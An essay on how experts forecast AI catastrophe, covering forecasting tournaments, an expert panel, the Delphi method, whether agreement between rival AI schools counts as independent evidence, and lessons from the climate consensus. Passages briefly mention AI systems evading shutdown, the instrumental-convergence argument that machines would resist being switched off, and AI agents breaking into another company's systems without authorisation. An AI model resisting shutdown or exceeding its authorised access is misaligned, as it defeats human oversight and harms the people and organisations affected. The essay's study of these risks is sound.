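One of the best cruxes was whether ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests what AI systems can do on their own, would find before 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities to act independently, including the ability to avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. For at least half of each group, there was some question whose answer would be 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The project was the first to apply such measures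 to AI questions, so nobody knows whether 5% is a poor result or close to the best possible.

Another crux that was highly informative to both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The organisers think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information, though they say simple deference to one's social circle may also play a part. Members of a technical school read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so both effects could well influence them too.

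### A closer match over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer, at 30% and 40%, when the organisers asked about severe harm over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

Both the period and the outcome changed between the two questions, so it is unclear from the figures which change brought the groups together. The sceptics may expect the same disaster later, a milder disaster, or both. Their 30% forecast is surprisingly high for people whom a survey about extinction this century would have recorded as unconcerned. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

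The groups' disagreement over this century came down to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. One might expect a connectionist and a symbolic researcher to argue about the first two, but the last two have little to do with computer science. Marcus challenged the extinction warnings of September 2026 on the third question.

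The organisers traced these differences to two worldviews. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid end to humanity is unlikely. The concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use in forecasting. There is no evidence that symbolic researchers' professional fondness for long chains of reasoning makes them more likely to side with the concerned group.

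### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025 the Institute has put new questions every month to the same panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the aim is to record what these groups believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why. Panellists give written reasons but, unlike the tournament's participants, do not debate them.

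In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth wave of questions repeated one from the first wave. The Institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

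The distance between the two groups therefore halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, with no organised attempt at persuasion. Presumably both groups were watching the same AI systems improve. Views of catastrophe may not converge as readily, because extinction is a graver topic and forecasts about 2100 can't be checked as soon as forecasts about 2026. Most individuals also moved very little, with 74% staying within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered their answer by more than one point.

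The panel's forecasts of AI progress may still be too cautious. In the same wave, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth wave, in which panellists forecast the chance of a disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then directly caused by AI. They also forecast smaller AI accidents, losses from cybercrime and the decline of democracy in large economies. The Institute has recorded the panellists' technical expectations since 2025, so it can now test whether individual panellists who expect faster progress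 also expect more harm.

### When 23% was not a probability

The Institute misreported one result from the panel's first months. It had described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress up to 2030, and it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid one. The experts had actually been asked to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, described it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

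The difference matters because the same belief can lead to different answers. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. But if she names the share she thinks most likely, she will say 20%. A reader who sees only one of those answers can't recover her 23% estimate. At least one superforecaster admitted he had misread the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too.

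The Institute corrected the wording, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. That supports asking the question but doesn't justify leaving out the simpler one about what each expert believes. titotal recommends asking both, and accepts that the mistake affects one of 18 questions, not the whole report.

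A question that asks experts to predict a panel's vote would be close to useless by itself for comparing schools. A symbolic researcher who considers rapid progress impossible may still predict a high vote for "rapid", knowing that the panel is full of people who expect it. A connectionist who expects rapid progress would predict the same vote, so their answers would match even though they disagree about progress itself. The eighth wave's AGI forecasts are partly open to this objection because they give probabilities for what a panel will say. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median date if they do.

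### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is an older way of letting experts influence each other without meeting. A facilitator sends a questionnaire to panellists who don't know who else is answering, then sends back a summary of the replies for everyone to answer again. The summary usually gives a mean or median, and sometimes the panellists' reasons. After several rounds, the average of the final answers serves as the group's judgement. In the classical version, the first round is open, and the panellists suggest which issues matter.

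Anonymity keeps panelists from giving a famous name more weight than the argument, which would be very useful in a mixed panel that included Hinton. The Institute's monthly panel shares one feature with Delphi. It has asked experts to list things such as AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next wave. The 2022 tournament resembled Delphi in its repeated rounds and mostly anonymous usernames, but its participants also argued directly and could earn money by persuading each other.

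Delphi's weakness is that people may move towards the median simply because it is the median. It is doubtful whether estimates that converge this way still count as separate opinions. With two schools, a pooled summary mostly reflects the larger one, so the smaller school comes under much more pressure to move. Sending out a separate median for each school, with its reasons, would avoid this imbalance.

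### How the schools could be compared this way

None of these projects grouped people by technical school. The tournament and the monthly panel grouped them by profession and forecasting record, and the adversarial collaboration grouped them by how worried they were. Across several hundred comparisons of the panel's early forecasts, its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly about as often as expected by chance. But the computer scientists could include both connectionists and symbolic researchers, so these comparisons don't show whether the two schools agree.

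To compare schools with this design, organisers would first sort researchers by school, then recruit both worried and unworried people from each. Otherwise, they might recruit worried connectionists and unworried symbolic researchers, and so repeat the 2023 collaboration's comparison of worried and unworried people. Older symbolic researchers would probably need personal invitations, and the high dropout among experts in 2022 suggests that organisers should pay all participants properly.

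Each participant would first make private forecasts for several harms, including misinformation, large-scale cyberattacks and extinction. Everyone would use the same answer format, since format alone changed the public's estimates by a factor of nearly a million. Participants would also predict the rival school's median, which would show whether they know how far apart the schools are. They could then discuss their forecasts as in the tournament, first within each school and then across schools, but with video calls and only three or four questions instead of 59.

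The most useful part would be the search for cruxes. Organisers could take them from disputes about deep learning, for instance by asking whether an independent laboratory will show by the end of 2028 that a network has learned to plan many steps ahead on unfamiliar problems without a planning program attached. Each researcher would estimate the chance of this, and the risk of catastrophe if it does or doesn't happen. If school shapes researchers' views of danger, connectionists and symbolic researchers should disagree about how likely such events are, and their risk estimates should depend heavily on the outcomes. If the best cruxes instead concern governments or how hard it is to kill everyone, and divide the worried from the unworried within each school, the technical dispute has little to do with researchers' views of danger.

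Twenty or thirty participants would be enough to learn this much about people's reasons, but organisers would still need a large survey to show that the schools agree.

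## Whether agreement between rival schools is stronger evidence

When two researchers from one laboratory both warn about AI, one may have learned the worry from the other, or both from the same teacher. This seems less likely with Hinton and Marcus, who disagree about whether neural networks understand anything at all. Rivals share fewer assumptions, so they are less likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement should count for more. How much more depends on how similar the schools' errors are, which no published study seems to have measured.

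### What a second opinion adds

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explains when a second expert's agreement adds evidence. He begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement is no better evidence than the guru's own opinion. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

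Under Goldman's test, a second expert's agreement with the first adds evidence for a claim only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Even an expert who sides with a colleague only 80% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the colleague is right or wrong.

Suppose a listener gives a 10% chance to the claim that AI poses a serious danger. An expert would affirm this claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. One such warning doubles the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9, and raises the listener's probability to about 18%. The effect of a second warning depends on who gives it:

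| Second expert | Agrees with the first if the claim is true | Agrees with the first if it is false | Listener's probability after both warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 90% | 90% | 18% |
| Partly independent | 85% | 60% | 24% |
| Fully independent | 80% | 40% | 31% |

Goldman describes two ways that one expert who agrees with another can be at least partly independent of him. He may reach the belief separately, as a second eyewitness does. Or he may listen to the other expert's reasons, look for faults that the other never considered, and agree because the reasons hold up. Marcus claims the first kind of independence from Hinton, although he already knew of Hinton's concerns. The second kind would be enough to make agreement count as further evidence, and a rival is well placed to provide it because he has a motive to find faults.

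Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), argues that the principle behind the guru example isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A student who could have joined any laboratory, and who is good at judging scientists, would give some evidence for a professor's views by choosing to follow him. But by Goldman's test that student isn't a mere reflector, because he would have been less likely to follow a professor who was wrong.

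Philosophers of science have a similar idea about methods, which they call robustness: a result is robust if several methods that are at least partly independent all produce it. Wimsatt (1981) explains in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that if *m* independent arguments each have a probability *p* of failing, the probability that they all fail is *p* to the power *m*. Three independent arguments that each have a 30% chance of failing will all fail only 2.7% of the time, whereas a single argument that depends on three equally weak steps will fail about 66% of the time.

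### A hundred experts who are worth two

Between the follower and the fully independent expert lies a whole range, and statisticians measure it by the correlation between people's errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. For *n* equally accurate experts whose errors have an average correlation *r*, that smaller number is

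*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from setting the variances of two averages equal and solving for *m*. If each estimate has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent estimates has variance *v* ÷ *m*, and the average of *n* correlated estimates has variance (*v* ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If 100 experts from one school have a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, they count as 100 ÷ 50.5, or about 2, independent experts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI systems used as judges, points out that this number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 2 here. Adding more experts from the same school therefore hardly helps.

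Now take 50 experts from each of two schools, with a correlation of 0.5 within a school and 0.1 between schools. Each expert has 49 colleagues and 50 rivals, so the average correlation is about 0.3, and the panel is worth about 3.3 independent opinions. These correlations are illustrative, and other values give different results:

| Panel | Correlation within a school | Correlation between schools | Independent opinions it is worth |
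|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from one school | 0.5 | | 2.0 |
| 1 from each school | | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 50 from each school | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 from each school | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 50 from each school | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 90 from one school, 10 from the other | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

With the figures in the second row, one connectionist and one symbolic researcher together provide nearly as much evidence as a hundred connectionists. The last row is closer to the real field, where symbolic researchers are a small minority. Pooling everyone's answers in that case loses most of the benefit of having a second school. Averaging each school separately and weighting the two averages equally raises the result from 2.3 to 3.2.

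*SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same structure in a panel of 21 AI judges in an e-commerce project. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. If the two schools of researchers had those correlations, 50 researchers from each would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent researchers, compared with 1.9 for 100 from one school. Including the second school would therefore help only a little. It is unknown whether human schools are more or less alike than families of language models.

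Unanimity is also much weaker evidence when errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all of them would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. In a simulation with an underlying correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong about once in 66 questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were unanimously wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

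The formula uses the correlation between errors, which can differ from the correlation between opinions. Two good thermometers give nearly the same readings all year because both measure the same changing temperature, but their small errors may be unrelated. Measuring errors requires knowing the right answer, and nobody knows the right answer to questions about extinction. Researchers could estimate the correlation from questions whose answers are now known, such as past forecasts of benchmark scores, but two schools whose errors are unrelated on those questions might still make the same mistakes about catastrophe.

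### Arguments and assumptions that both schools share

The gain from a second school vanishes if both rely on the same arguments. Goldman considers it extremely common for two people in one field to be influenced by the same third expert, even if neither influences the other. Russell's argument about machines that pursue the wrong objective is a likely example in AI, because it applies to symbolic programs and neural networks alike. If every worried researcher relied on it, one flaw in it would make both schools wrong, and the panel of 50 and 50 would be worth 2 again. The schools could still use different knowledge to evaluate the argument, and then their agreement would count in Goldman's second way. But they would need to have examined it, and most of Field's respondents barely knew the related idea of instrumental convergence.

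Hidden assumptions are harder to find than borrowed arguments, and even opponents can share them. Wimsatt's example is group selection, the theory that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as individuals. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter. Some modellers were sympathetic to the theory and others were sceptical, so their agreement looked robust. Then the biologist M. J. Wade tested group selection on flour beetles and found that it could overpower individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

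Wade found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which counted strongly against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Wimsatt blames habits of simplification, such as thinking of a group as merely a collection of individuals, which the modellers shared despite their different sympathies.

AI researchers could have a similar blind spot. People in every school have devoted their careers to intelligence, and they may all overrate what it can achieve without money, factories or political support. Marcus seems to be an exception, since he argues that danger depends more on power than on intelligence. But people rarely mention an assumption they all share, so outsiders such as economists or military historians may be better at spotting it than a rival school.

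Philosophers therefore disagree about what kind of difference makes agreement valuable. Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argues that it isn't enough for lines of evidence to depend on different assumptions or theories. Schupbach finds that definitions based on probabilistic independence fail to capture the kind of diversity that matters, and proposes one based on elimination. On that approach, a second finding helps if it rules out some way in which the first could have been misleading. (Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sees limits to this approach when the agreement is between theoretical models.)

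The agreement between Hinton and Marcus helps eliminate two explanations for why experts fear AI. Marcus has a low opinion of neural networks, so his worry counts against the explanation that experts fear AI only because they overrate such networks. Hinton's worry counts against the explanation that experts fear AI only because they want to discredit neural networks. Neither man's worry counts against a third explanation, that experts sound alarmed because alarm gets attention.

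### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Hinton fears systems that understand the world and may surpass people, while Marcus fears systems that don't understand it but that people trust anyway. They can't both be right about whether a given system understands the world. Someone who accepts Marcus's view of the technology has much less reason to share Hinton's fear, and vice versa.

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, raises this problem against Goldman, pointing out that people who work in isolation may reach the same conclusion for "different and incoherent reasons". Miller thinks shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus if three conditions all hold: the parties use the same standards of evidence and basic concepts, several kinds of evidence appear to agree, and the people involved are socially diverse. All three are matters of degree. Rival schools do well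 on variety but may do badly on common standards. Their rivalry makes their agreement more independent, but it also makes it less certain that they agree on any specific claim.

Miller allows the members of a consensus to disagree on some things. Physicists, for example, interpret quantum mechanics in incompatible ways but all use the same mathematics, and he limits their consensus to what every interpretation accepts. By that standard, Hinton and Marcus agree only on the part of their warnings that would hold whichever of them is right. That part probably includes the claim that companies are releasing systems they can't reliably control, but it excludes any claim about what the systems understand.

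For a claim about probability, a listener can calculate what survives. Take a disaster involving AI that kills at least a million people. Suppose the listener gives 60% credence to the connectionists' account of the technology and 40% to the hybrid one, and thinks the disaster has a 10% chance if the first is right and a 5% chance if the second is. Then

probability of disaster = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

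However a listener divides their credence between the two schools, their estimate of the risk must lie between 5% and 10%. A listener who would take any risk above 4% seriously doesn't need to decide which school is right. One who would act only on a risk above 7% does, because the estimate exceeds 7% only if they give the connectionists more than 40% credence.

In this calculation, Marcus's worry matters only in case the connectionist account is wrong. If the hybrid account implied no danger, the total would be 6%, so his worry adds two points, but it can't push the total above the 10% that follows from the connectionist account alone. In Goldman's kind of case, by contrast, two independent warnings raised the listener's probability from 10% to 31%, well above what either warning would have achieved alone. Rivals with incompatible reasons can strengthen each other's case in that way only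 on points they share, such as the recklessness of AI companies.

The calculation requires the chance of disaster if a given school is right, but Hinton's published 10% is an overall estimate, which presumably already allows for his being wrong about neural networks. The calculation also assumes that one of the two schools is right. If the listener instead gives them 50% and 30%, leaves 20% for both being wrong, and puts the chance of disaster in that case at 1%, the total falls to 6.7%.

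The calculation fails if "AI risk" names a different harm for each school. Suppose the connectionists' 10% is the chance that people lose control of AI, and the other school's 5% is the chance of a disaster caused by trusting unreliable software:

| Harm | If the connectionists are right (60%) | If the hybrid school is right (40%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | 10% | 0% | 6% |
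| People trust unreliable AI, with disastrous results | 1% | 5% | 2.6% |

No harm in this table has a probability of 8%. The chance of at least one of them is at most 8.6%, which may be useful to know. But the statement "both schools fear AI" no longer supports a claim about either harm, and the case for loss of control depends entirely on the connectionists' account.

Reducing the two harms can even require opposite research. In his reply to Hinton's 2023 interview, Marcus recalled that his 2019 book with Ernest Davis was about building AI that people can trust, and that current approaches were not achieving it. A machine that really understood the world would be a large part of the solution for someone who shares Marcus's worry, but might itself be the danger for someone who shares Hinton's. People with either worry could still support slower deployment or outside testing, since those would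 reduce both harms.

A survey is especially likely to hide such differences. Miller discusses the philosopher Steve Fuller, who calls agreement accidental when people reach the same belief separately and for private reasons. Fuller's standard example is a poll, because pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question in the same way. AI Impacts partly addressed this problem by testing its questions on people who thought aloud, but its respondents still typically give a probability without reasons.

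### Incentives that pull the same way

People who share an incentive can make the same mistake even if they share no argument or technical assumption. Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He considers a bias across a whole field even more troublesome, because a novice who asks for another opinion will get the same bias. For instance, researchers might exaggerate their results to outsiders to attract funds, and AI researchers of any school can attract more money if governments think AI will change the world.

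Rival schools can make the same mistake even though their incentives differ. A connectionist at a large company may gain from making neural networks sound powerful, and a critic of neural networks from making them sound unreliable, but Miller shows that different biases can lead to the same wrong answer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Three largely separate influences favoured this view: an influential paper seemed to have refuted the theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

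AI companies and researchers also have incentives to play down the risks. Companies have reasons to reassure customers and avoid regulation, and LeCun and Ng get plenty of attention for saying that the fears are overblown. Incentives may therefore explain some warnings, but they are unlikely to explain all of them.

Experts sometimes agree in public for the sake of their profession. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a consensus report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. According to Miller, the leading geneticists who wrote it concealed major disagreements about safe doses because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. A joint statement from rival AI schools would deserve more trust if its signatories had also published their separate estimates.

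Journalists create a different problem when they seek out rivals who agree. If only 5% of each school were alarmed, a journalist could still easily find one alarmed connectionist and one alarmed symbolic researcher among thousands, whether or not the danger was real. By Goldman's test, their agreement would be no evidence of danger, even if both were sincere and had never met. Agreement between rivals is evidence only if they were chosen before their opinions were known, as in a random survey.

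### Technical skill and forecasting skill

Knowing how to train a network doesn't make someone good at predicting wars, panics or laws. If neither school can tell whether AI is heading for catastrophe, each expert is equally likely to give a warning either way. The warning then gives the listener no reason to change their estimate of the risk, and neither does a second one, even if it is fully independent. The formula for correlated experts doesn't help either, because it assumes that experts' errors scatter around the truth and that enough of them will cancel out.

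Other industries have this difficulty too. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) note that safety analysis often relies on human estimates of how likely an event is, and they ask when expert judgements of safety risk are valid. Goldman lists experts' past records among the things a novice can check. The 2022 tournament provides a little of this evidence for AI. Experts did about as well as superforecasters, but the evidence covers only near-term questions and doesn't compare the schools.

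The objection is weaker for the technical parts of a forecast. AI researchers should know more than other people about whether a network can plan, or whether it behaves in unfamiliar situations as it did in testing. Agreement between the schools on such a point would be good evidence about it. Neither school has much expertise in how governments and companies will react.

Goldman similarly divides statements into esoteric ones, which only specialists can check, and exoteric ones, which a novice may also be able to check. "Neural networks understand what they read" is esoteric, while "Companies will not slow down while their competitors keep going" is exoteric because a listener can compare it with what companies have done. Hinton's warning contains both kinds of statement, and his scientific reputation supports only the esoteric ones.

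### Testimony for and against the speaker's interest

A warning deserves more weight if the speaker had a reason not to give it. Suppose the head of an AI company expects warnings to impress investors. He would warn of danger 60% of the time if it were real and 50% of the time if it weren't, so his warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 1.2. A listener who put the probability at 10% should raise it to about 12%. Now suppose a scientist would risk his reputation by warning, and would do so 40% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. His warning multiplies the odds by 4, which would raise the same listener's estimate from 10% to about 31%.

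Hinton seems to be speaking against his own interest, since he was warning about a technology that he had done more than almost anyone to create. Yet the warning also implies that his work succeeded, and he has money in an AI company. Marcus's complaint that neural networks are unreliable supports his long campaign for hybrid systems, and in the same 2023 post he asked philanthropists to help with the international agency he was proposing. LeCun's reassurance serves his interests too, because his company is trying to build more capable machines.

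None of this shows that any of them is wrong. Goldman recommends trusting the unbiased expert only when the novice has good evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for choosing. When everyone has some interest, it is more useful to look for statements that one would not expect from a speaker with that interest and from that school. It was predictable that Marcus would call language models unreliable, but less so that he would endorse every word of a rival's warning in May 2023, including the part about future machines that threaten humanity. His rejection of the extinction scenario in September 2026 is less surprising because it fits his technical views better.

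### When members of one school disagree

The independence argument assumes that members of the same school tend to be wrong together. Hinton and LeCun belong to the same school but disagree almost completely about extinction, which suggests that membership has a limited influence on such judgements. If so, agreement across schools is little stronger as evidence than agreement within one. If the correlation between any two researchers is 0.2, whatever their schools, 100 of them are equivalent to about 4.8 independent opinions, whether they come from one school or two. Agreement between schools is stronger evidence only if school shapes beliefs about risk, and surveys so far have given little sign that it does. It would be better to look for surprising agreement between groups whose beliefs about risk do differ, such as AI safety researchers and everyone else in Field's survey.

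Disagreement within a school also affects what the figures mean in the calculation that gave 8%. A 10% chance of disaster if the connectionists are right could be the average for a school whose members all say 10%, or for one in which half say 20% and half say zero. In the second case, proof that the connectionists are right about intelligence would do nothing to settle their dispute about danger.

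A listener who hears two rivals agree must also count the experts who disagree. Suppose LeCun is like the fully independent experts in the first table, who affirm the danger 80% of the time if it is real and 40% if it isn't. He would then deny it 20% of the time if it is real and 60% if it isn't, so his denial divides the odds of danger by three. A listener who started at 10% and rose to 31% after two independent warnings would fall back to about 13%.

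## Whether expert agreement should guide public opinion and policy

In June 2023, a few weeks after leaving Google, Hinton recorded a conversation with Andrew Ng about the risks of AI. Ng had just written, in The Batch's *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI*, that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of human extinction. According to AIM's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they still agreed that AI researchers need a consensus like the one climate scientists have reached on global warming. Hinton wanted one because policymakers ask researchers for technical opinions, and when those opinions differ, "it becomes easier for others to cherry-pick". He would have settled for agreement on some of the major threats and their urgency.

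Hinton and Ng also discussed how researchers could reach agreement. If researchers could settle whether chatbots understand what they are saying, their views of the risks should move closer together. The two already agreed on that question, as Ng wrote in *Does AI Understand the World?*. His favourite evidence for understanding was an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model to predict the next move in games of the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as d3 c5 f6, without the rules or any explanation that the moves referred to squares on a board. But when the researchers examined the activity inside the trained network, they found what looked like a representation of the current position and the legal moves.

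Ng also wrote that scientists have no agreed test for understanding, which makes it "a matter of philosophy rather than science". This is a problem for the plan, because Marcus could accept every measurement in the Othello experiment, and any made later, and still deny that the model understands anything.

Ng and Hinton agreed about whether AI understands, but they still disagreed about whether it could cause human extinction. Ng had promised to consult people who feared extinction, and he responded to their arguments that Halloween in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. These people had described a criminal who uses AI to make a bioweapon, and an AI that wipes people out inadvertently, as people have done to other species. Ng found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves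 from Earth won't lead aliens to come and destroy us. He and Hinton still disagreed in August 2026. Marcus and Hinton, by contrast, shared many worries about AI in 2023 but disagreed about whether it understands. Two pairs of researchers can't refute the plan of reaching agreement on risk through agreement about understanding, but they give little reason to expect much from it.

### What the 97% measures

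The usual figure for the climate consensus is 97%. Its best-known source is a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They and their volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011 and recorded whether each one accepted that humans are causing global warming:

| Position in the abstract | Papers |
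|---|---|
| Accepts that humans are causing warming | 3,896 |
| Rejects it | 78 |
| Calls it uncertain | 40 |
| Takes no position | 7,930 |

The 97% figure for agreement on human-caused global warming comes from 3,896 of the 4,014 papers whose abstracts took a position. Critics object that two-thirds of all the abstracts took none. Cook and colleagues checked this by asking authors to classify their own papers. The authors rated only about 36% of these papers as taking no position, and 97% of the rest as accepting human causation. Many authors apparently saw no need to restate human causation in a short abstract.

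The same count would work badly for AI. Most papers on neural networks don't mention catastrophe, and their authors may be unconcerned, undecided or worried in private. Researchers who do mention it have often chosen to study AI safety. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 AI abstracts called extinction a real risk and 10 denied it. The result would again be 97%, even if nearly everyone who wrote the other 9,690 papers thought the idea absurd.

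Cook and colleagues also measured agreement about the cause of a change that thermometers had already recorded, whereas Hinton and Ng disagree about the probability of an event that has never happened. A closer climate equivalent would be the probability that warming destroys civilisation, which the 97% figure doesn't cover. Even climate scientists' estimates of ordinary warming are imprecise. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at between 2.5 and 4 degrees Celsius.

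### The evidence behind the climate consensus

Climate scientists had a large body of evidence to agree about. In 1859 John Tyndall began the laboratory measurements that showed carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the amount in the air doubled. Later researchers could test rival explanations against observations. For example, a brighter Sun should warm both the lower and upper atmosphere, while extra carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, which is the pattern instruments show.

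AI researchers have evidence of this quality for some harms. Fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks leave records, and independent groups can test whether a new model makes them easier. Since July 2026, researchers have also had a documented case of AI agents breaking into another company's systems without authorisation. A consensus on such harms could grow much as the climate consensus did.

The theory of instrumental convergence holds that machines with many different goals would resist being switched off. It gives a reason to worry about extinction, but nobody can use it to calculate whether the risk this century is 0.1% or 10%, whereas Arrhenius could estimate warming in degrees. Experiments can check parts of the argument, such as whether present models resist shutdown in a test, but they cannot supply a record of past catastrophes. Researchers could still come to agree about extinction,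 but their agreement would rest far more on judgement than the climate consensus does.

### Telling the public what experts think

In an experiment published in 2015, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues asked 1,104 Americans to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those who then read that 97% agree raised their estimates by about 13 percentage points on average. The researchers argued that this correction acts as a "gateway" to other beliefs, making people more worried about climate change and eventually more willing to support action.

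A much larger test suggests that telling people about a scientific consensus improves their knowledge of what scientists think but does little to change their other views. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. A message about the scientific consensus on climate change reduced misperceptions of that consensus by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who read the message was more accurate than about 68% of those who hadn't. Its effects on belief in climate change were between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations, and its effect on worry was 0.05, which would put the average reader ahead of only 52% to 54% of the others. It had no direct effect on support for public action. A second message, which added that scientists agree climate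 change is a crisis, worked no better.

The message works by correcting a factual mistake, so a version for AI would need a fact of the same kind. A campaigner could tell people that about half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. An opponent could tell them that existential risk came up in about 3% of answers when researchers named their greatest worry. Both statements are accurate, but each would probably give people the wrong impression of the field, so Hinton's fear of cherry-picking applies to surveys as much as to interviews.

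Even a well-chosen figure would probably change what people believe about experts much more than what they want governments to do. The climate experiments offer little support for the hope that an expert consensus will produce public pressure for strict laws.

### Whether governments should wait for agreement

Hinton's remarks offer a decent argument for seeking consensus before making policy. If researchers are divided, officials can choose the expert who supports what they already wanted, and the next government can choose another. Companies can do the same. Ng complained in his Halloween letter that company lobbyists were citing the supposed danger of AI to argue for licences. Such lobbying would be harder if researchers had agreed on which dangers justify a licence.

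But a rule that governments must wait for agreement lets any determined group of sceptics block action, and governments didn't follow that rule on the climate. In 1990, the IPCC was certain that emissions would strengthen the greenhouse effect, but it said that the warming seen so far could be largely natural. Governments signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, three years before the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence on the climate. The treaty says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hinton and Ng's example is therefore partly a case of governments acting before scientists agreed.

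Bengio defended that approach for AI in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, published by openparliament.ca. "Nobody has a crystal ball," he said. Since researchers disagree about what will happen, he argued, it is rational to consider several scenarios, some incredibly good and others terrible. He said governments should invest in seeing "through this fog better" and make sure they avoid the catastrophic cases.

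How far this argument goes depends on what a precaution costs. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a measure removes and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and outside inspection of AI laboratories would halve the risk for $10 billion. Inspection is then worthwhile if the probability of disaster without it is above 2%. If one group of experts puts that probability at 10% and another at 0.1%, an official needs to give the worried group only about a fifth of the weight to reach the threshold, so the concern of a credible minority can be enough to justify inspection.

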